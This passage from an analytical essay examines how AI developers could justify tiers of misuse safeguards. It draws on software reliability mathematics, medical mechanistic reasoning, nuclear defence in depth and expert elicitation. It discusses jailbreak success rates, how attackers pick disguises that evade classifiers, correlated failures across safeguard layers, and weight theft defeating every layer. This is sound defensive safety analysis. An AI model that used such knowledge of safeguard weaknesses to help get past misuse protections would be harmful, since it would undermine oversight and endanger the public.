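That risk is ten thousand times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the safety argument is mistaken. Halving that chance would nearly halve the risk, whereas lowering the official figure to 10⁻¹⁰ would barely change it.

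The theory does not give a value for p, so Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers and counting how many certified systems had ever failed. They presented the whole account as a hypothesis to test. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had not collected the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The value of p also depends on what counts as a fault. The software on the 737 MAX met its requirements, so a p based only on DO-178C's objectives could have been high for a function that brought down two aircraft. For p to cover such accidents, the assurance has to cover the requirements as well as the code.

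### Adding a record of operation

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and a period of failure-free use can provide it. Suppose the system has already survived r demands. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, its chance of surviving m more is:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

Because q is unknown, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses the value that gives the worst prediction. That value lies between the extremes, because a fault that caused frequent failures would already have been noticed, and a fault with a very small q will probably never cause one. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 past demands without failure, the worst prediction for the next 1,000 comes from a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 demands.

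The worst-case result depends only on p and on the ratio of future demands to past ones:

| p | As many demands again | Ten times as many | A hundred times as many | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.99 |

So even an assessor who thinks a fault is as likely as not can be 83% sure of another failure-free period as long as the last. A failure-free record raises confidence most for the near future, and the predicted probability falls back towards p as the period ahead gets longer.

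Taking the worst case for q is more conservative than treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as an assessor with no idea about q might do. Equal weighting seems cautious because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, but a few successes quickly rule out such bad software. With p = 0.5 and 1,000 past demands without failure, equal weighting gives a 99.95% chance of surviving 1,000 more, while the worst case gives 82.8%.

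One relevant failure reduces p to zero, and the argument has to start again with a repaired product. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit, since engineers do take a supposedly faultless system out of service when it fails. Western aviation regulators don't require any such calculation for design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator comes closer. As Bishop and colleagues describe, it asks for evidence of excellent production and for independent checks that include statistical testing.

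### Extending confidence in steps

An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights and then 100 million flights in service. The test flights provide almost no evidence about reliability over all 100 million, but certifiers at first need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a relevant failure, their flights add to r and support the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

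The table shows how fast the fleet can grow. If the total number of flights doubles each period, the ratio of new flights to old ones stays at one, so the conservative confidence for each period stays the same. At six months per doubling, growing from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million takes seventeen doublings, or eight and a half years. Each doubling could carry a 0.25% chance of a catastrophic failure with p = 0.99, but 2.6% with p = 0.9, which no aviation regulator would tolerate. Gradual growth limits how much is at stake while a hidden fault might still exist, but it cannot make up for poor assurance at the start.

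Bishop and colleagues reverse the calculation for self-driving cars. A regulator sets an acceptable chance of a mishap, then calculates how much further the fleet can drive before exceeding it. Bishop and colleagues call this distance the confidence horizon. With p = 0.9 and a 5% limit, it is about three times the distance the fleet has already driven without a mishap. A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner in calendar time, so the regulator can control the risk by controlling how many cars are on the road.

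### Software that probably has faults

For large programs, a high p may be implausible from the outset. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, explain a bound that works from an estimated number of faults instead. A fault that causes k failures per hour stays hidden through T hours of use with probability e⁻ᵏᵀ, where e is about 2.718. On average it therefore adds k × e⁻ᵏᵀ to the failure rate afterwards. Frequent faults add little because testers have probably removed them, and rare faults add little because they seldom strike. The contribution is largest when k = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). For N faults:

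expected failure rate after T hours ≤ N/(eT)

The proof assumes that the pattern of use stays the same, that each fault has its own constant rate, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that faults do not overlap, so their rates add. It also assumes that engineers notice each failure and fix its cause at once. If they need d failures to fix a fault, the bound is d times higher. The bound applies to the average over many such programs, so a single program can exceed it.

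In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) used the bound to work out what software would have to achieve to meet the integrity levels after 10,000 hours of testing. He interpreted an N below 1 as the probability that one dangerous fault remains.

| Level | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Dangerous faults allowed | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 0.973 |
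| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 0.997 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Each step up the scale has to cut the expected number of dangerous faults tenfold. Bishop doubted that the recommended methods reliably do this, citing a real project of 200,000 lines of code whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend of discoveries that one or two dangerous ones remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the bound gave an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

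The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This is consistent with the bound, but the run was far too short to show SIL 1 performance. Other protections made the system acceptable for its purpose. The same process applied to 10,000 lines of code would have left about 0.05 dangerous faults, few enough for SIL 1. A tier that prescribes methods regardless of system size therefore cannot guarantee a particular failure rate.

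### Testing the assumptions on AI safeguards

Many AI safeguards are learned classifiers, models trained to recognise and block dangerous requests. No one can check such a classifier line by line against a complete specification, and it will misjudge some inputs. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, where machine learning undermines established ways of verifying software and makes the safety argument depend on tests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreaks for cyberattacks, so p for its refusals alone is zero. The other layers might still stop every attack that matters, but if they are also learned, a high p for all the layers together is hard to believe.

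Strigini and Povyakalo allow for software that is nearly faultless by replacing "never fails" with "fails at some tiny rate". This makes the theory usable, but only for short periods. If a developer is 90% sure that a filter misses no more than one attack in a million, the chance of it stopping all of a million attacks is at least 0.9 × 0.37, or 33%. For ten million attacks, that lower bound is close to zero.

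The formula also treats demands as random draws from a stable pattern of use, whereas an attacker looks for a demand that works. Suppose testers send a filter 10,000 dangerous requests, spread evenly over 100 kinds of disguise, and it blocks them all. If attackers use the same mix, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If an attacker uses only one of those disguises, only 100 of the tests are relevant, so the bound is 3 in 100. The tests give no bound for a disguise that the testers never thought of. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo offer a correction for differences between the demands in tests and those in use, but a developer cannot know what mix attackers will choose after studying the safeguard. Thomas likewise listed deliberate interference and deliberately false data among the causes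 of failure whose probability engineers cannot estimate.

The independence assumption fails as well. Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, and the filter's failure rate for everyone who copies it may jump from one in a million to nearly one in one. A milder version of this problem occurs when a car enters difficult conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment far too optimistic. If the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, since it also fits a system whose failures come in clusters.

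A developer cannot simply multiply the miss rates of a model's refusals and a separate classifier, because their failures may be correlated. A disguised request that gets past the model may well get past a classifier trained on similar examples. The same problem arises with redundant aircraft parts. Butler and Finelli rejected this multiplication for separately written versions of the same program, because no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

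A developer would also struggle to count r. Ordinary requests don't test a misuse safeguard, so only genuine attempts at misuse count as demands, and a successful attempt may leave no sign that anything went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies an easier case, a monitor that can intervene when a car's planned action looks unsafe. In the paper's example, someone has labelled all 50,000 decisions and found two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only the total of four errors, and not their types, an assessor who tried to use it conservatively could still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. AI developers often don't know even the total.

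A developer's operating record loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence carries over when the same self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They left changes to the system itself for later work. A developer who replaces the model while attackers change their methods has weaker grounds for 90% confidence than an engineer comparing weather records. Without any grounds for such confidence, the developer has to restart r at zero.

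Counting faults does not avoid these problems. There is no obvious way to count a classifier's weaknesses, and retraining it to remove one may create or expose others, which breaks an assumption of the Bishop and Bloomfield bound. If someone estimated 10,000 weaknesses, the bound would still allow a failure every 2.7 hours after 10,000 hours of use.

### Where the mathematics still helps

The theory fits some access controls much better, such as a short program that checks whether an account is on an approved list before it can reach a model's most dangerous functions. Engineers can specify the check exactly and perhaps prove that the code performs it. The program can stay the same when the model behind it changes. Most importantly, p does not depend on how demands arise. If the program has no fault, no request will get past it, however long an attacker searches. Clever attackers therefore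 undermine only the part of the formula that relies on q, and p is still a lower bound.

That floor covers only what the specification covers. The program will still let in someone with a stolen password, or an approved user who turns out to be malicious. A developer would need separate evidence about how well it vets users and protects their accounts. Still, the mathematical case that a tier is safer is stronger if the tier adds a small, verified gate than if it adds a third classifier whose independence from the first two is unknown.

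For accidental harms, developers can often do without p. To show that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs to draw about 30,000 conversations at random from real use, mark them correctly, and find no such error. Repeating this for each new model is expensive but possible, and if errors turn up, the developer can estimate their rate directly.

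Releasing a model in steps also makes sense, although the numbers in the table don't apply to misuse. Each step has to expose the safeguards to the kind of people they will face in the next one. Months of use without incident by vetted testers add little to r for a public release, because vetting is meant to exclude likely attackers.

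## Justifying a tier by how its safeguards work

Developers who cannot count the attacks on their safeguards can still argue from how the safeguards work. We can tell without burglary statistics that a locked door is harder to get through than an open one. Philosophers use the term mechanistic reasoning for inferring that a measure will work from knowledge of the causal steps by which it acts. This reasoning suits AI tiers well because it requires no record of past harm, but it has also misled careful people.

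### From attempt to harm

Suppose someone wants to cause serious harm and needs an AI model's help over several weeks. Each kind of safeguard acts at a different step between the intention and the harm.

| Step | Safeguard | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| The person gets access to the model | Access controls | Identity checks or lists of approved users keep some people out |
| The person sends a dangerous request | Input classifier | A separate model blocks the request |
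| The model responds | Refusals | Training makes the model decline |
| The answer goes back to the person | Output classifier | A separate model blocks the answer |
| The person keeps asking for weeks | Account bans | The person loses the account and has to obtain another |
| The person carries out the plan | None of the developer's | Police and other outside defences may still stop it |

The table has no separate row for protecting the model's weights because all the developer's other safeguards depend on that protection. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any classifiers, identity checks or bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

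The table shows how each safeguard could reduce harm, but whether it does depends on what people do next. Someone whose request fails may reword it, switch to another company's model or go to a library. OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra cover only one row, and the developer still has to reason from that row to the last.

### A mechanism that misled doctors

Doctors have tested this kind of reasoning far more often than AI developers have. Its best-known failure in medicine involved heart attack survivors. Survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the extra beats. Doctors therefore prescribed these drugs to prevent sudden death, without verified evidence that the drugs prevented it, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

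The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. The researchers first gave each patient the drugs to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo.

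The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final count, after an average of ten months, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

This result is especially relevant to AI safeguards because every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug. The researchers had therefore confirmed the first step in the reasoning, that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, before they started counting deaths. The drugs still killed people by some other route. The share of dangerous requests that a classifier blocks is the same kind of measure as the number of extra beats. It is easy to count and lies on the path to the outcome, but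 it can improve while the outcome gets worse.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes Holman's different reading of the case. He puts much of the blame on the drug industry's financial interests and denies that the case by itself shows statistics to be better evidence than mechanisms. His reading is also a problem for AI developers, because they have a financial interest in believing that their own safeguards work.

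Outcome data can also mislead when people apply them too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result to many kinds of heart patients it had not studied. Judging whether a result carries over to different patients, or to a different AI model, requires reasoning about mechanisms.

### When to trust a mechanism

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, collected several such failures. His *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011) defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain of inference that links a treatment to an outcome patients care about through the relevant mechanisms. The chain can break because nobody has identified all the mechanisms, or because a known mechanism behaves unexpectedly when someone interferes with it. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they treat.

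The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts failed in this way. Benjamin Spock, the American paediatrician, reasoned that a baby lying on its back might inhale its own vomit. *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* (Aronson, 2016) recounts that parents followed his advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Spock had considered one danger of sleeping on the back but missed whatever made sleeping on the front more dangerous.

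Howick still thinks that mechanistic reasoning can be good enough to act on, if it meets two conditions:

- The chain has no obvious gaps. Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and have established how they behave under treatment.
- The reasoning explicitly allows for the mechanisms being complex and working only some of the time.

Howick's example of success is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Strong evidence showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a wider airway lets more air through. Howick thought this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe. Other researchers still ran a trial, which found that radiotherapy did help.

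The reasoning about goitres still relied on some outcome data, though, because clinical studies had already measured the shrinkage and looked for serious side effects. The only step Howick accepted without a trial was the last one, from shrinkage to easier airflow through the windpipe, which is simple mechanics. An AI developer can measure how often a classifier blocks requests, but the last step is then what a determined person does after being refused, which is much less predictable than airflow.

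In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) take the stricter view that establishing a causal claim requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism explains the difference. A correlation could be due to chance or a third factor, and a mechanism could be real but too weak to matter, or offset by another mechanism.

Howick replies that doctors can often treat patients successfully without knowing how the treatment works. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In the 19th century, Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures prevented a deadly fever in new mothers. Doctors rejected his evidence, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and many women and babies died unnecessarily.

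Williamson and his co-authors have since developed the theory under the name Evidential Pluralism. Its current version, described in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), requires the mechanisms together, including any that work against the effect, to account for the size of the correlation. Critics worry that the theory gives weak evidence too large a role. They point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved largely on mechanistic grounds and that was later abandoned. Jones and colleagues answer that the theory sets a higher standard than ordinary trials do because it requires evidence of both correlation and mechanism, and that these two kinds of evidence tend to err in different ways.

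On the Russo-Williamson view, nobody has established that AI safeguard tiers reduce harm, because half of the evidence it requires is missing. Howick is more suspicious of mechanisms, but he would accept a good enough chain of mechanistic reasoning by itself. A developer might reasonably act on such a chain while agreeing with Russo and Williamson that the reduction in harm is unproven. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* usefully requires, at a minimum, evidence that the mechanism operates and not just a convincing story about it.

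### Turning safeguard tests into a risk estimate

The fullest attempt to build such a chain for AI is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), by researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that the risk from a dangerous but guarded model stays below a threshold, T. The threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or dollars of damage per year. The argument concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who work on a harmful project for more than two weeks.

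The developer first tests the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team, paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's) and records the time spent. This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

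Bans would repeatedly interrupt this test, so the testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their record whenever they would have been banned. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then combines all the curves and extends them beyond the time tested.

The next part concerns the harmful project itself. A *time-cost curve* gives a novice's chance of success after investing a given amount of time. Experts draw one curve for people with no AI assistant and another for people with the unguarded model. They also estimate *willingness to pay*, which here means how long different novices will persist before giving up. The risk in each situation is:

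risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how many people spend that much time. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries.

Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. A novice who makes Q requests per week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) weeks, the novice reaches the same point later:

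p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Finally, the developer subtracts the risk without any assistant from the risk with the guarded model. This difference is the uplift, and the developer releases the model only if the uplift is below T.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt some harmful project, each success causes $10 million of damage, and the developer has set T at $5 million per year. The red team finds that for each week's worth of help from the guarded model, a user must spend two more weeks getting past the safeguards. Someone who persists for 27 weeks therefore gets only nine weeks' worth of help.

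| Time before giving up | People | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 9 weeks | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 27 weeks | 10 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| *Expected successes per year* | | 0.55 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| *Expected damage per year* | | $5.5 million | $41 million | $8 million |

The unguarded model would add $35.5 million of expected damage per year, far above the threshold. The guarded model adds $2.5 million, so the developer can release it.

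That estimate may become inaccurate after release, when many more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue for as long as the model is available, while the developer keeps re-estimating the risk. If the forecast approaches T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. The risk rose gradually, passing the threshold after three months, because harmful projects take time.

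The three-month figure depends on the paper's example values. The paper acknowledges that a month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days, and it leaves such threats to future work. The method is also hard to apply to harms that require only a few requests, because the safeguards then have little to delay.

### Measured inputs and judged inputs

The calculation looks like a measurement of risk, but most of its inputs are opinions.

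| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team tests, extended by extrapolation |
| Time lost to each ban | Separate tests, which experts adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot try |
| Success with the unguarded model, and requests per week | Expert judgement, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
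| How long people persist | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year, and damage from each success | Expert judgement |
| The threshold T | A policy choice |

Experts also decide whether the test requests represent what real attackers would ask. In the invented example, suppose the experts estimate both the number of attempts and the damage per success at half their true values. The real uplift is then $10 million, twice the threshold, but the red team's results are the same. Continued red-teaming would not reveal the mistake, because it updates the estimate of delay but not the estimate of the number of attackers. Re-estimation during deployment therefore provides feedback on the safeguards but not outcome calibration.

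The formula also uses the same number of attempts whether or not the assistant exists, although a capable assistant might lead more people to think the project is worth trying. If 200 novices tried it with the guarded model instead of 100, the expected damage would be $16 million, and the uplift would be $10.5 million instead of $2.5 million.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and that some of its assumptions are false, but they say a developer can make all of the assumptions cautious. Too much caution, though, would lead developers to keep raising false alarms. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right, if only because outsiders can see the number of attempts and dispute it, which they can't do when a developer merely declares the risk acceptable.

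### Adding layers

Higher tiers usually have more safeguards, which makes it tempting to assume that they give proportionately more protection. Suppose two layers each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, the second stops 90% of what gets past the first, and 1% of attempts get through both. If they fail on the same attempts, the second layer stops nothing that the first has missed, and 10% get through. In general:

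share that gets through = share the first layer misses × share of those that the second also misses

If a first layer misses 10% of attempts and a second layer misses half of those, 5% get through overall, even if the second layer stops 90% of attempts when tested alone. The overall rate could also be lower than the 1% expected if the layers failed independently, if someone designed the second layer specifically to catch what the first one misses.

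The gap between the chance of joint failure when failures are independent and when they are correlated widens with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

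The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". But AI systems often don't fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts, and a majority vote among five of them brought less than half of the expected gain in reliability. Safeguards show a similar pattern. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had two AI judges screen dangerous actions. Each missed 10.5% alone, and together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

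One event can also remove several layers at once. If someone steals the weights, the refusals, classifiers and bans all fail, however different they are. A tier that adds a third classifier but leaves weight security unchanged would give no extra protection against a thief.

Red-teaming all the safeguards together avoids the need to multiply results for individual layers, because the time testers take to get past every layer already reflects any overlap. The developer can also repeat the test with one layer switched off. The difference in time is what that layer contributes, which may be close to zero even if the layer looked excellent on its own.

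### Defence in depth and calculated risk

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about how much to rely on layers of protection and how much on calculations of risk. They call layered protection defence in depth. For a reactor, it means preventing accidents, stopping those that start, and containing the radioactive material if that fails. The strategy dates from the 1950s, when engineers had little operating experience and could not calculate the risk of a whole plant. By the 1990s they could, and the calculations sometimes suggested that a required layer was unnecessary.

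In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), complained that officials were using seemingly arbitrary appeals to defence in depth to avoid changing their rules. An accompanying paper by four of the committee's experts, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, distinguished two schools of thought on defence in depth.

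*Structuralists* treat layers of protection as the basis of safety. They ask what would happen if any one barrier failed, and they require some provisions, such as a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely an accident seems. *Rationalists* start with a limit on risk, calculate whether the plant meets it, and add layers to compensate for uncertainty in the calculation.

The structuralist approach had served safety well, but Sorensen and his co-authors concluded that it had imposed some needless burdens and missed some significant accident sequences that engineers found only when they analysed whole plants. They also concluded that neither school had a reliable way to tell when there were enough layers. Under either approach, knowledgeable people eventually have to discuss the risks and agree on what is enough.

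The committee illustrated the problem with a reactor whose core suffers damage once in 10,000 years of operation. Such a reactor would generally meet the NRC's goal for early deaths even if its containment building failed in about half of those accidents. The committee also wanted to limit how uncertain the risk estimate could be. If the uncertainty was too great, the designers would have to add protection or lower the estimated risk until that much uncertainty was tolerable. Setting the limit would be a policy decision, like setting T.

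Experts developed the argument at a January 2000 meeting, recorded in the NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000). Apostolakis wanted to reserve defence in depth for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Powers had pointed to a possible paradox in this, because engineers would rely on an analysis to decide where they need protection against that analysis being wrong. Budnitz, a former head of research at the NRC, said that "without specificity, you don't know how to regulate", objecting to a proposed rule for a nuclear waste site that required multiple barriers but set no standard for judging them.

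Budnitz's complaint applies to an AI tier that lists several safeguards without stating what they should achieve together. The method of Clymer and colleagues is rationalist, and it is subject to Powers's paradox, because the developer would use a toy model to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough to make up for that same model's errors. AI developers are also much less able than nuclear engineers to make such calculations, because they have no equivalent of the decades of data on pumps, valves and fires.

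Sorensen and his co-authors proposed a compromise that suits AI quite well. Regulators would insist on a balance between the main lines of defence, and engineers would use risk calculations to decide the details within each. Where the calculations left something out, such as the effect of smoke on safety equipment, regulators would prescribe protection. For AI, this would mean requiring safeguards at several steps of the causal chain and using red-team results to choose among them. It would also mean prescribing strong security for model weights, because the calculation by Clymer and colleagues accounts for theft only by assuming that nobody outside the company is likely to be able to remove the safeguards.

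### Which claims a mechanism can support

Mechanistic reasoning is most convincing when it supports the claim that a higher tier reduces risk more than a lower one. The formula multiplies risk by the same number of attempts and the same damage per success under both tiers. If people must spend longer under the higher tier to get any given kind of help, the formula gives that tier a lower risk for any estimate of how many people try or how long they persist. The comparison then depends mainly on the time required, which developers can measure.

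This holds if both tiers are on the same model, the red team tests each complete set of safeguards, and the stricter tier does not increase harm by another route. The heart drugs failed a condition like the third. A strict cybersecurity filter could fail it too if it also blocked people trying to repair vulnerable systems. Red-teaming would never show this because the testers only play attackers.

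The claim of sufficiency, that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually needs the judged numbers, except when safeguards are so strong that novices would do better without the model. Suppose that in the invented example each week of help took eight extra weeks to obtain. A novice with 27 weeks would get three weeks' worth of help and have a 1% chance of success, compared with 4% without the model. The model's uplift would then be zero, however many novices there were. The developer would still need a sound estimate of what people can do without the model, and would have to keep the weights secure and respond quickly to new jailbreaks.

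Short of that, the developer needs a wide margin. If the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times the estimate, the calculated uplift has to be below one-ninth of the threshold. With T at $5 million, that limit is about $560,000, so the guarded model in the example, whose calculated uplift is $2.5 million, would not qualify.

Explaining how a tier's safeguards work cannot show that the tier keeps harm to a stated rate. If each of those two estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true uplift in the example could be anywhere from about $280,000 to $22.5 million per year, even if the red team had measured the safeguards perfectly.

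## Justifying a tier by expert judgement

Clymer and colleagues propose a risk calculation that relies on experts to estimate quantities nobody has measured, such as how many people will attempt a harmful project and how long they will persist. Safety engineers have long relied on expert opinion too. For example, the failure rate for SIL 4 began as the opinion of the people who wrote the standards. But expert opinion can replace outcome data only if experts are good at the particular judgement, and knowing a subject well does not guarantee that.

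### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to determine when a professional's intuition can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

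Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Experts who forecast political events many years ahead meet neither, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also vary within one job. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A developer therefore has to assess a person's expertise separately for each judgement, rather than for AI risk as a whole.

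A red-teamer who judges whether a filter will withstand a certain kind of attack has fairly good cues and feedback to learn from. Similar disguises often work on similar models, and the red-teamer can try the attack and see within minutes whether the model answered. The cues and feedback are worse when a developer introduces an unfamiliar kind of safeguard, or when someone has to judge whether the answer would have helped an attacker, which may take months in a laboratory to find out.

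Judging how often a catastrophe will follow is a different task. The frequency depends on what a few people intend, what other companies release and what the police notice, and these may show no stable pattern. Experts also get almost no feedback, because there have been too few AI-assisted catastrophes to learn from.

The feedback experts do get can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. AI developers face the reverse problem. If a developer restricts a model because its experts fear an attack, and no attack comes, the experts cannot tell whether the restrictions worked or the fear was unfounded.

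The experts' own confidence does not help distinguish these cases. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. The same problem arises in safety engineering, where analysts trust an estimate more if it comes from experts, if several of them contributed and if their views were combined using a formal technique. In *Forecasts or Fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander reviewed evidence from several disciplines and doubted that these practices improve estimates as much as they increase people's confidence in them.

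### Scoring the experts

One response is to test the experts before relying on them. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988, and Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018) explains how it works. An analyst gives each expert the target questions, which nobody can answer by measurement, and calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

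The analyst first scores each expert's calibration. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten questions, on average one true value will fall outside her ranges. The chance that three or more would fall outside through bad luck is 7%, compared with 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more. Her score is based on that probability. The full version also checks how the true values fall around her medians, which identifies an expert who always guesses too low.

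An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores informativeness, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the calibration and informativeness scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that more than 1,000 people a year will try to use a model for some kind of attack. The scores below count only misses, and the cutoff is 0.05.

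| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% | 10% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% | 40% |
| C | 5 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.005 | 0% | 90% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 47%, while the weighted average is about 15%. C gave the narrowest ranges but was wrong far too often for their narrowness to increase C's weight.

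The method has a good record on questions with known answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects including volcanoes, food prices and air traffic controllers' errors. Only 133 of the experts passed the usual 5% calibration test, so an untested expert would probably fail it. Cooke and his colleagues then set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones.

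To test whether high scorers were just lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some people are better judges than others, although a short test may not identify them reliably. In a study of ice sheets with 16 calibration questions, seven experts each received all of the weight with some sets of 13 questions and none with others.

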